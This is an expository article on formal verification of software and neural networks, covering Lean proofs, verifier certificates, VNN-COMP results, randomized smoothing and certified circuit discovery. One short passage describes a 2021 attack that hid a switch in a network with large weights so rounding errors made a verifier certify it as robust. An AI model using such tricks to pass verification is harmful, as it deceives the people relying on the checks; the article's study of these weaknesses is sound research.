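Lean is also a programming language, so an AI system can write a program and prove in the same file that it meets a specification. Con-leche is one example. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several start-ups want to verify ordinary software this way. Experts can do this by hand, but it takes years.

How often a model succeeds depends on the language. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus hand much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model usually has to supply more of the argument. The tasks also differed between languages, so the differences in success rate aren't due to the languages alone. These results predate the models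 of 2026, which have written Lean proofs millions of lines long.

A proof about a program covers only the part that someone specified. AI agents wrote and verified a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* then reported two bugs. The first was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on. A 156-byte ZIP file that declared an impossible size made the runtime read far more data than it had reserved space for. The second was in the program's archive parser and let an attacker make the program unusable, which is called a denial-of-service attack.

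Specifications can also be too weak. Suppose we want a program that returns the largest number in a list of natural numbers, but we require only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. A program that adds up the list meets this specification, so the kernel will accept a proof that it is correct, even though it returns 9 for the list 2, 3, 4.

We can strengthen the specification by also requiring the result to be in the list. Then only one answer is possible, because any two numbers that met the specification would each be at least as large as the other, and so equal.

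This suggests testing for a weak specification by trying to prove that exactly one output meets it for every input. The proof fails for the first version because 4 and 9 are both allowed. It fails for the second because an empty list has no largest number, so no output meets the specification, and the programmer has to decide what should happen in that case.

The test doesn't suit every task. A route planner may return any of several shortest routes, so a specification that allowed only one would be needlessly strict. A specification can also pick out a single wrong answer. If we had written "at most as large" by mistake, ours would have picked out the smallest number in the list. Our specification also describes only the output, so a program could satisfy it and still be too slow to use.

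## A verifier that proves no adversarial input exists

A trained neural network is a program too, but training produces only its weights, not a proof that they do what anyone wanted, so anyone who wants a proof has to start from the finished weights. The property researchers have studied most is resistance to adversarial inputs, which are inputs that somebody has changed slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. For example, somebody might shift the brightness of each pixel in a photograph by an amount too small to notice.

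A *verification query* is the question of whether any input in a given region makes a network produce a forbidden output. For an image classifier, the region may contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The forbidden output is any label except the right one. If no input produces it, the network gives the right label throughout the region. The same kind of query can be used to check whether a learned stability function holds in every state of a machine, or whether a circuit extracted from a network behaves like the whole network.

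A verifier is a program that looks for either an adversarial input or a proof that none exists. If it finds an adversarial input, a checker can confirm the answer by running the network on that input and looking at the result. A proof that none exists has to cover infinitely many inputs.

### Two cases instead of infinitely many inputs

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

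y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns positive numbers unchanged and returns 0 for all others. We want to prove that y is always below 1.5, so the forbidden output is y ≥ 1.5.

Interval arithmetic isn't enough. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper limit is too high because this calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent, although they can't both be positive.

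Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x1 is at least x2, the second ReLU is 0 and y equals x1 − x2. A counterexample would then have to satisfy four conditions:

- y − 1.5 ≥ 0
- x1 − x2 − y = 0
- 1 − x1 ≥ 0
- x2 ≥ 0

The four left-hand sides add up to −0.5, but none of them can be negative, so this case contains no counterexample. The other case works the same way with x1 and x2 exchanged.

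The certificate records the split and, for each case, the number by which to multiply each condition before adding them. In this example, every multiplier is 1. These numbers are called Farkas multipliers, and integer-programming solvers use them too. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution, but the checker only has to do the arithmetic and doesn't rely on the lemma.

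In this example a verifier could even avoid the split. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the limits are now formulas in x1 and x2 instead of plain numbers. The most successful verifiers carry linear limits like these through the network layer by layer, and split only where the result is too loose. The limits are often loose in deep networks because gaps between the line and the ReLU can add up over many layers. At z = 0, for example, the line gives 0.5 and the ReLU gives 0.

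Some ReLUs need neither a line nor a split, because their input can't change sign anywhere in the region. Researchers call these neurons *stable*. A network with mostly stable neurons is much easier to verify.

### Proof trees

In a larger network, one split usually isn't enough, so the verifier splits each case again, forming a tree. At each branching point, one branch assumes that a particular ReLU passes its input through, and the other assumes it returns 0. A branch ends in a leaf when its linear conditions contradict each other.

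Omri Isac, Guy Katz and colleagues were the first to make a verifier of this kind, Marabou, output its tree as a certificate. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, in which each leaf has a list of Farkas multipliers. The checker confirms that every split covers both possibilities, then does the addition at every leaf.

With n unstable ReLUs, the tree can have up to 2^n leaves. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 10^90. A better proof format probably can't avoid the problem in every case, because a network can encode a logical formula. Let inputs of 0 and 1 stand for false and true. For the clause "a or not-b", ReLU(b − a) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output can add up these values for all the clauses. A second output can add up ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) for all inputs x, where each term is 0 when x is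 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes both outputs 0 is a solution of the formula. If every "no" to a verification query had a short certificate, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short refutation, and NP would equal co-NP.

Verifiers therefore avoid splitting where they can by deducing tighter limits on the values inside the network, which can show that a neuron is stable. In our example, assuming that x1 is at least x2 was enough to fix the second ReLU at 0. Similarly, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5. Farkas multipliers alone can't justify these steps because a ReLU isn't linear, so the certificate records each one as a separate lemma with its own proof.

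Marabou stores every lemma as soon as it finds it, even though the final proof may not need it. Isac and colleagues remove the unnecessary lemmas, much as trimming does for SAT proofs. Whenever Marabou refutes a leaf, their program looks up which limits the addition used, which lemmas supplied those limits, and which earlier lemmas those depended on. It can delete the other lemmas during the search.

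A contradiction is often stronger than necessary, and the program also exploits this. Suppose the conditions at a leaf add up to −0.5, and three lemmas lowered that total by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Without the first two, the total is still −0.1, so the leaf doesn't need them. Removing the third as well would raise the total to +0.3 and eliminate the contradiction.

The version that Isac and colleagues rate best reduced the average proof size by 37–82% and the average checking time by 30–88%. It generally added 7–20% to the verifier's running time, though the verifier became slightly faster on one test set. Proof size in the table is the number of lists of multipliers, with one list for each leaf or lemma.

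| Test set | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS-Xu) | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s |
| Control systems (Cersyve) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Small network with other activation functions (MaxLeaky) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Sentence classification (SafeNLP) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
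| Handwritten digits (CORA) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |

These averages cover only queries that every version finished. The ACAS-Xu networks have just 300 ReLUs each, but 57 of the 180 queries ran out of memory when Marabou kept all its lemmas, even with 16 gigabytes available. Deleting the unused lemmas, without the further trimming, ended the memory failures. Marabou then proved that no counterexample exists for 107 queries, up from 82, although 29 queries now hit the five-hour time limit.

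Verifiers that don't write proofs are much stronger, so anyone who wants a certificate still has to use a weaker one. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that three verifiers that don't write proofs solved all 186 ACAS-Xu queries in the competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. These verifiers used different search methods and ran on more powerful machines than Marabou, which had a single processor, so writing proofs accounts for only part of the difference.

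### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's fast proof checker uses rounded arithmetic, and nobody has proved it correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote another checker in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant. They proved that if their checker accepts a tree, no input satisfies the query.

The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, it uses the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, which is that constraints have no solution if multipliers can combine them into a contradiction. At a split, any solution of the parent problem also solves one of the two smaller problems, so if neither has a solution, the parent has none. The checker uses exact arithmetic, so the check has no rounding errors.

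Desmartin and colleagues tested the verified checker on 456 proofs for two small networks, with 137 and 32 ReLUs, and it accepted all of them. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds on average to solve each query. Its own checker took between 0.003 and 0.03 seconds, while the verified checker took about 25 seconds, more than four times as long as solving the query. The team attributes some of this time to exact arithmetic and some to simple data structures that they could replace.

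The tests left out proofs larger than five megabytes. The researchers also switched off the lemmas that rely on the behaviour of ReLUs, because Farkas' lemma doesn't directly prove them. These are among the lemmas that Isac and colleagues trim, so the verified checker isn't yet ready for the trimmed ACAS-Xu proofs.

### Points for an unproved "holds"

Researchers have compared verifiers at the annual VNN-COMP competition since 2020. Seven tools took part in 2025. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and got 0 for no answer.

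The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. A tool that answers "holds" doesn't have to supply any evidence, and its answer counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Under these rules, guessing "holds" raises a tool's expected score whenever the chance that another tool will refute it is below one in sixteen.

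SoundnessBench is a set of queries that tests verifiers for false "holds" answers. It includes planted counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. In 2025, all 50 queries had a planted counterexample, so "holds" was always wrong. The verifier NeuralSAT returned "holds" 12 times, and CORA, whose team also made the digit test set of the same name, returned it 18 times.

The scoring of the 30 false answers depended on how strictly the organisers judged counterexamples. All 30 earned full points if a counterexample had to break the property exactly on the organisers' machine, but counted as wrong if it could miss by up to 0.000001. Kaulen and colleagues published the results under both rules.

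The choice of rule also changed the ranking on a set of 200 queries about image classifiers. NNV came first under the strict rule by answering "holds" 190 times. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of those answers counted as wrong, and its score for the set dropped to zero. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only statistical guarantees, and the competition awards those answers the same points as proofs.

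SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled inputs, and its developer describes its "holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound. Under the tolerant rule, it gave 437 wrong answers in the main track, 403 of them on sentence classifiers. The other tools gave between 0 and 20 each.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, had no wrong answers under either rule and solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main track. It uses the linear limits described above, together with splitting. How many queries it could solve depended less on the size of the network than one might expect:

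| Network | Parameters | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The largest network had some of the easiest queries, a few of which allowed changes to only a single pixel. The small transformers were harder, partly because a transformer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. The set of transformer queries also excluded those that a simple method could prove or a standard attack could break.

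Even the way a network is written affects how hard it is to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have fewer stable neurons while computing the same function. On a set of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the queries.

A "holds" answer applies only to the region in the query. Most regions surround a single example, so a network that passes for a thousand photographs may still fail on the next one. The regions can also be very small. One set covers movements of an indoor robot's camera over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

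*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which 13 tools worked on 3,618 queries about 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, came second. The organisers still accepted a tool's answer of "holds" without a proof.

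Proofs would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, since its users could rely on a small checker instead of reviewing AI-written code. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues named mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Requiring them now would probably exclude most entries on the larger networks. Isac and colleagues could use only four of the competition's test sets, because the proof-writing version of Marabou did not run reasonably well on the others.

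### When the verifier and the network round differently

Some of the disputes about counterexamples come from rounding. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. If part of a network computes

(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216,

the exact result for x = 1 is 1, but the computer returns 0.

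This can make a verifier wrong in two ways. If the verifier also rounds, it may calculate an upper limit of 0 for a value that is actually 1, and miss a violation. If the verifier is exact, it may correctly prove that the result is 1, while the deployed network returns 0. The Imandra checker prevents the first error but not the second, because its theorem is about the real-number version of the network.

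Attackers can exploit both. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues used very large weights to hide a switch inside a network. Rounding errors made a leading verifier miss the switch and certify the network as robust, although an attacker could trigger wrong answers at will.

The solvers that verifiers rely on are another source of error. NeuralSAT uses Gurobi for its linear problems, and α,β-CROWN uses it on some test sets. Ihalainen and colleagues caught this commercial solver reporting false optimality. A Farkas certificate would expose such a mistake, because the multipliers would not add up to a contradiction in exact arithmetic.

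Rounding also depends on the order in which a machine adds numbers. With the numbers above, adding 1 before subtracting gives 0, but adding it after gives 1. Graphics processors and ordinary processors often add in different orders. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

For the 2026 competition, the organisers fixed the software that evaluates counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly inside the region. If the output misses the forbidden range by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to mark another tool's answer of "holds" as wrong. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. Without it, a tolerance could turn a property that holds into one that fails, and two opposite answers could both be correct.

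A verifier can guard against rounding errors by widening its limits at every step, as interval arithmetic does. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in both years, say their tool does this soundly on ordinary processors. The proof applies to a deployed network only if the wider limits cover the rounding errors produced by the order of operations on the machine that runs it.

### Certifying a noisy version of the network

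Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without looking inside the network. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, lets the original network label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible noisy copies get the top label, where p is more than half. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the new classifier's label can't change if the input moves by less than

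σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a fraction p of a normal distribution to lie below it. For p = 0.99, it is about 2.33.

Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The formula comes from the worst case, where the label is lost soonest because a flat boundary separates the copies that have it from those that don't. That boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and more than half of the copies keep the label until the centre crosses it.

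Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives p ≥ 0.997 with 95% confidence. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 2.75, and with σ = 0.5 the certified distance is about 1.37. Using a hundred times as many copies raises it only to about 2.0.

This guarantee is stronger than the one the rule of three gave for ordinary testing, which covered only inputs from the same source as the tests. Here the only randomness is in the noise, which the person doing the certifying draws, so the 95% confidence holds for any input, including one an attacker chose beforehand. An unlucky draw is still possible, so users who certify many inputs need a much higher confidence level for each.

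The method works for any network that is fast enough to run many times. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied it to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their classifier was both correct and certified to a distance of 0.5 on 49% of the test images. This distance combines the changes to all 150,528 colour values in an image. If the changes are spread evenly, each value can change by only about a third of one brightness step. An attacker could instead change a few pixels much more within the same distance.

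The guarantee applies only to the noisy classifier, not to the original network. Each certified answer also takes thousands of runs, and too much noise makes the labels less accurate. There is no proof for a checker to replay. A sceptic can repeat the experiment with new noise, but this takes as much computation as it did the first time.

### How far this is from language models

No complete verifier, one that would settle every query given enough time, comes close to handling a large language model. The vision transformers in the competition use the same basic design, but they have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion parameters, more than ten million times as many. Even on these small transformers, the best verifier in 2025 settled 62.5% of the queries within 100 seconds each.

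Text poses obstacles besides size. A verifier can split a range of brightness values in two, but there is no equally natural way to define a small region around a sentence. Ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^47 messages, and changing one word can reverse a message's meaning. The forbidden output is also harder to define. For an image classifier, it is any wrong label, but nobody has an exact formula for a harmful answer.

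SafeNLP avoids these problems by verifying only a small part of the system. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a set of rewordings of one sentence, including some with typos and some written by another language model.

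α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these queries in 2025. The property held for 433 and failed for 647, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist such attacks. But a counterexample is only a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof, in turn, covers a new rewording only if its numbers fall inside the box. The language model that produces the numbers remains part of the trusted base.

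Verification of small networks has improved a great deal since the first attempts on the ACAS-Xu queries, which took anywhere from seconds to days, with some never finishing. Researchers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. In *certified training*, the training program calculates limits on the worst output in each region and adjusts the weights to improve those limits. For our two-input network, interval arithmetic gave a limit of 2, although the true maximum was 1. Penalising the calculated limit during training favours weights for which it is close to the true maximum.

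Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way for the 2026 competition. One classifies CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. It labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would keep the right label if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. Networks with ordinary training get more than 95% of these images right, so training for the guarantee lowers accuracy considerably. For changes of up to 8/255, a network with the same design got 57.2% right, with proofs for 35.5%.

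Even these networks were hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of 60,000 queries about the six networks remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of the first network had a higher accuracy, 85.4%, but the verifier proved the property for only 60.3% of the images and left another 14.3% unsettled. The results don't show which of the two networks is more robust, because the property holds for between 60.3% and 74.6% of the images on the wider network and between 66.0% and 72.6% on the narrower one.

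## A search for the part of a network that produces a behaviour

A verifier can also compare a network with one of its parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their answers, often look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that is enough to reproduce some behaviour. A smaller circuit leaves less for a person to study. A component may be a single neuron or something larger, such as a filter that an image network slides across a picture to detect a pattern.

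The search, called circuit discovery, usually starts with the whole network and switches off components one at a time. Each component stays off only if the output stays close to the original. The components still on at the end form the circuit. Switching a component off, which researchers call *patching*, means replacing its output, or *activation*, with a set value, such as zero or its average over many inputs.

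### From a few inputs to a region

Most searches test the output on a sample of inputs, which can be misleading. Take a network with two components that returns

ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

and allow the circuit's output to differ from the network's by at most 0.1. At x = 1 the second component is 0, so a search that tests only this input will remove it. But at x = 1.2 the network returns 1.4 and the circuit returns 1.2.

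Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the circuit to stay within the tolerance across a whole region, such as every x from 0.8 to 1.2. To check this, they combine the network and the circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input. An existing verifier can then determine whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. In our example, it would find a counterexample such as x = 1.2.

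They also define a guarantee for the patched values. Setting the switched-off components to zero is arbitrary, and some may never output zero in normal use. This guarantee therefore requires the circuit to work with any activations that those components could have for some input in a region. The paired network now takes two inputs: the full network processes any input z from the region and passes the activations of the switched-off components to the circuit, which processes a fixed test input x. In our example, ReLU(z − 1) ranges from 0 to 0.2. With x = 1, the circuit's output can be as high as 1.2, while the network returns 1, so the circuit fails this test too. Checking both guarantees in a single query takes three copies of the network.

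### Four grades of minimality

A faithful circuit may still contain parts it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network built on XOR, written ⊕, which returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Combining a bit with itself therefore gives 0, and the order of the bits doesn't matter. The network takes two bits, x1 and x2, and combines six components with ⊕:

| Component | Value |
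|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 | x1 |
| v3 | x1 |
| v4 | x1 ⊕ x2 |
| v5 | x1 ⊕ x2 |
| v6 | 0 |

Since v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, the network returns x2. A circuit is faithful if it also returns x2 for all four possible inputs when the other components are set to 0. The six components have 64 subsets, and 16 of these are faithful. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, and we can count how many of the 16 meet each one:

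| Grade | Requirement | Example | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | v1, v6 | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 | 1 |

Quasi-minimality rules out nothing here, since even the whole network qualifies. The circuit with v1, v2 and v3 is locally minimal because nothing cancels v3 once v2 is removed. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which works by itself.

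The five subset-minimal circuits are v1 alone and the pairs v2 and v4, v2 and v5, v3 and v4, and v3 and v5. Each pair works because x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2. None of the five contains anything superfluous, but v1 suggests that the network copies x2, while the pairs suggest that it mixes x1 into x2 and then removes x1. A proof that a circuit is subset-minimal therefore doesn't show that it is the only such circuit.

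The XOR network has only one smallest circuit, but other networks can have several. Suppose a network takes the "or" of three components with the values x1, x1 and x2. A faithful circuit needs x2 and either copy of x1, so there are two smallest circuits.

### When adding a component can break a circuit

On the XOR network, a search that removes one component at a time can remove v6, but removing any one of the other five then breaks the circuit. The search therefore stops with five components, although one is enough.

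This happens because adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. For example, v1 works alone but not together with v2. A test of faithfulness is *monotonic* if adding components never has this effect. With a monotonic test, a single pass through the components always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. The search keeps a component if the circuit fails without it, and the circuit would still fail without it after later removals, because removing components can't make an unfaithful circuit faithful.

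Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotonic if it checks both guarantees together and meets two conditions. First, the region that supplies the patched values must contain the region of inputs, which is easy to arrange. The second condition is more demanding. If we combine some activations from one input in the patching region with the rest from another, a single input in that region must produce the same combination. But if two neurons both measure the brightness of the same pixel, for instance, no image can make one high and the other low.

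Monotonicity can also be used to prove a minimum circuit size. A *blocking set* is a group of components whose removal breaks the full network. If the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. In the "or" network, one blocking set contains only x2 and another contains both copies of x1, so every circuit needs at least two components. The search for a 16-clue Sudoku used unavoidable sets in the same way.

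Part of this lower bound is easy to certify, because one case in which the network fails without a group of components shows that the group is a blocking set. The rest of the certificate is a proof that no smaller selection includes a component from every blocking set. Optimisation solvers can log such proofs.

Without monotonicity, the bound can be wrong. Removing any one of v1 to v5 breaks the XOR network, so the method would require all five in every circuit, although v1 alone is enough.

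In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues tried removing every group of up to three neurons, which took thousands of queries per image. Some circuits found by the ordinary one-at-a-time search were as small as the lower bound. If the test is monotonic on this network, no smaller circuits exist for those images.

### What the certified search costs

Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to search for circuits in four small image networks. Each circuit had to match its network in small regions around three test images. For comparison, they also ran a search that tested candidates only on the three images. They then used the verifier to check the circuits from that search across the same regions.

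| Network | Components | Sampling: time | Sampling: circuit size | Sampling: robust | Certified: time | Certified: circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 neurons | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
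| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

The certified circuits were all robust because the method removes a component only after the verifier has proved that the circuit works without it. On CIFAR-10 the certified search took about 13,000 times as long as sampling and kept fewer than three extra filters on average.

The sampling search was easy to beat because it used only the three images. A search that also tried adversarial inputs within the regions would probably have found more robust circuits, though without proving their robustness. The percentages also exclude the 1–5% of sampled circuits that the verifier could not finish checking in time.

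The regions have to be small for the circuits to stay small. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, and the circuits in the table cover changes of up to 0.01 in each pixel's value. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05, the certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

In the three classifiers, the guarantee covers only the score for the correct label. A circuit can keep this score within the tolerance and still give another label a higher score. In a separate test on MNIST, Hadad and colleagues required the correct label's score to exceed the next-highest score by at least half the original margin. Under this rule, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. They had an average of 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified circuits.

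The guarantee for patched values was harder to achieve on CIFAR-10. The certified search took an hour and a half per circuit and removed only about six of the 72 filters. Patching with zeros gave circuits of about the same size, and 46.4% of them were robust, compared with 33.3% of those found by patching with averages. These percentages exclude the 31% of cases that the verifier could not settle within two minutes. On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than those found with zeros (17.0 neurons against 20.0), probably because activations from nearby images disturb the network less than zeros do.

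Since α,β-CROWN doesn't write proofs, users have to trust it for all of these circuits.

### Many explanations of one small network

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied how often a network has more than one explanation. They trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Different circuits reproduced the same network perfectly, and a single circuit could fit several logical formulas. They also started with an algorithm and looked for it inside the network. Several algorithms matched the network's internal computation perfectly, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

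Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues consider dropping the uniqueness requirement and accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the network's behaviour. They also discuss stricter criteria for anyone who thinks real understanding requires a single explanation. Another option is to require an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

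An explanation that predicts a network's outputs well can still be a poor guide to controlling it. In the XOR network, v1 is the only smallest circuit, and it predicts every output. Someone who took v1 for the whole mechanism would expect switching off v2 to change nothing, but doing so changes the network's output from x2 to x1 ⊕ x2.

If several circuits are valid, one could look for the components they all share. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) call these components necessary in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, because every faithful circuit must include them. The XOR network has no necessary components, since v1 shares no component with the pairs.

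### How hard the search is

Adolfi and colleagues proved how difficult various circuit searches are in the worst case. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether any circuit with at most k neurons gives the same output as the whole network for one particular input. We can easily check a proposed circuit by running it once. We can also translate the question into a SAT formula, so a refutation from a solver could certify that no such circuit exists. If we find a circuit and add a clause that rules it out, a refutation of the new formula could certify that it is the only one.

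Even checking a proposed circuit is hard if it has to match the network on every possible input, because the checker has to show that the two never differ. Adolfi and colleagues show that this version of the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and co-NP. No efficient method can therefore translate it into a single SAT formula unless all three classes are equal. Counting the circuits that work for one input is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

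The search remains hard even when it is limited to shallow networks or accepts a circuit that is only close to the smallest size. But finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input is easy. An algorithm can list the components and switch off the first half. If the circuit still works, the algorithm switches off more of the list, and if not, it switches some back on. Since the whole network works and an empty one doesn't, repeated halving leads to a working circuit with a component whose removal breaks it. For 72 components this takes seven tests.

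Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular search methods, which remove one component at a time, are mostly good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why these methods often return circuits with superfluous parts, and why results vary so much with the task and settings. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

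### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps to prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. They trained 151 of these models, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

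The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact figure, but each additional number in the sequence would multiply the work by more than 64.

The researchers then studied how the models work. A transformer uses *attention* to set how much weight each number in the sequence gets. In these models, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. The model then copies whichever number gets the most weight, which is usually the largest.

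The structure of the model makes a shorter proof possible. Take the sequence 20, 7, 50, 31. The model computes its answer at the position of the last number. Now consider the sequences that end in 31, have 50 as their largest number, and contain only one other distinct value, either 20 or 7. If the model gets all of these right, it also gets the original sequence right, because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 20s and 7s can't distort the model's output more than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore only has to consider combinations of three numbers, of which there are fewer than 64³, or 262,144.

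Even shorter proofs consider only pairs of numbers and use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute it:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

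The proof based on three numbers is about four million times shorter than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points. The proof based on pairs is another 16 times shorter, but it loses much more because it assumes the worst case for everything it leaves out.

We can recover some of this loss if we know how the parts of the model vary. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. When a number y is 0, the parts are 10 and 0, and when y is 1, they are 0 and 10. The sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gives 0 + 0 = 0. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can move its average for each value of y into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the second always 0, so the same proof gives 10. Without this trick, the proof based on pairs guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9%.

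Each proof combines a theorem with a record of a calculation. The theorem states that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this design, so a mistaken explanation of how the model works can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. The theorem also provides a reason to trust the program, which McConnell and colleagues found missing from a bare record of a program's run.

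### Comparing rival explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations of the same kind of network. The networks take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and return the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

Two earlier teams had given different explanations of how such networks do this. Chughtai and colleagues thought the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues thought the networks narrow down the answer by testing facts such as whether the combination moves object 2 to position 4. Wu and colleagues found that the weights contain small sets of vectors, and that each rearrangement permutes the vectors in a set. Both earlier teams had missed this structure.

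Their verifier takes a network's weights and a string that labels each neuron with its role. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, one run of this network is enough to check all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. The verifier then bounds how far the real network can differ from the idealised one. For example, if the correct answer leads every rival by 5 points in the idealised network, and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the correct answer.

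The string of labels works like a certificate. The verifier's result is a valid lower bound on accuracy even if the labels are wrong, leaving aside rounding errors, which Wu and colleagues don't address.

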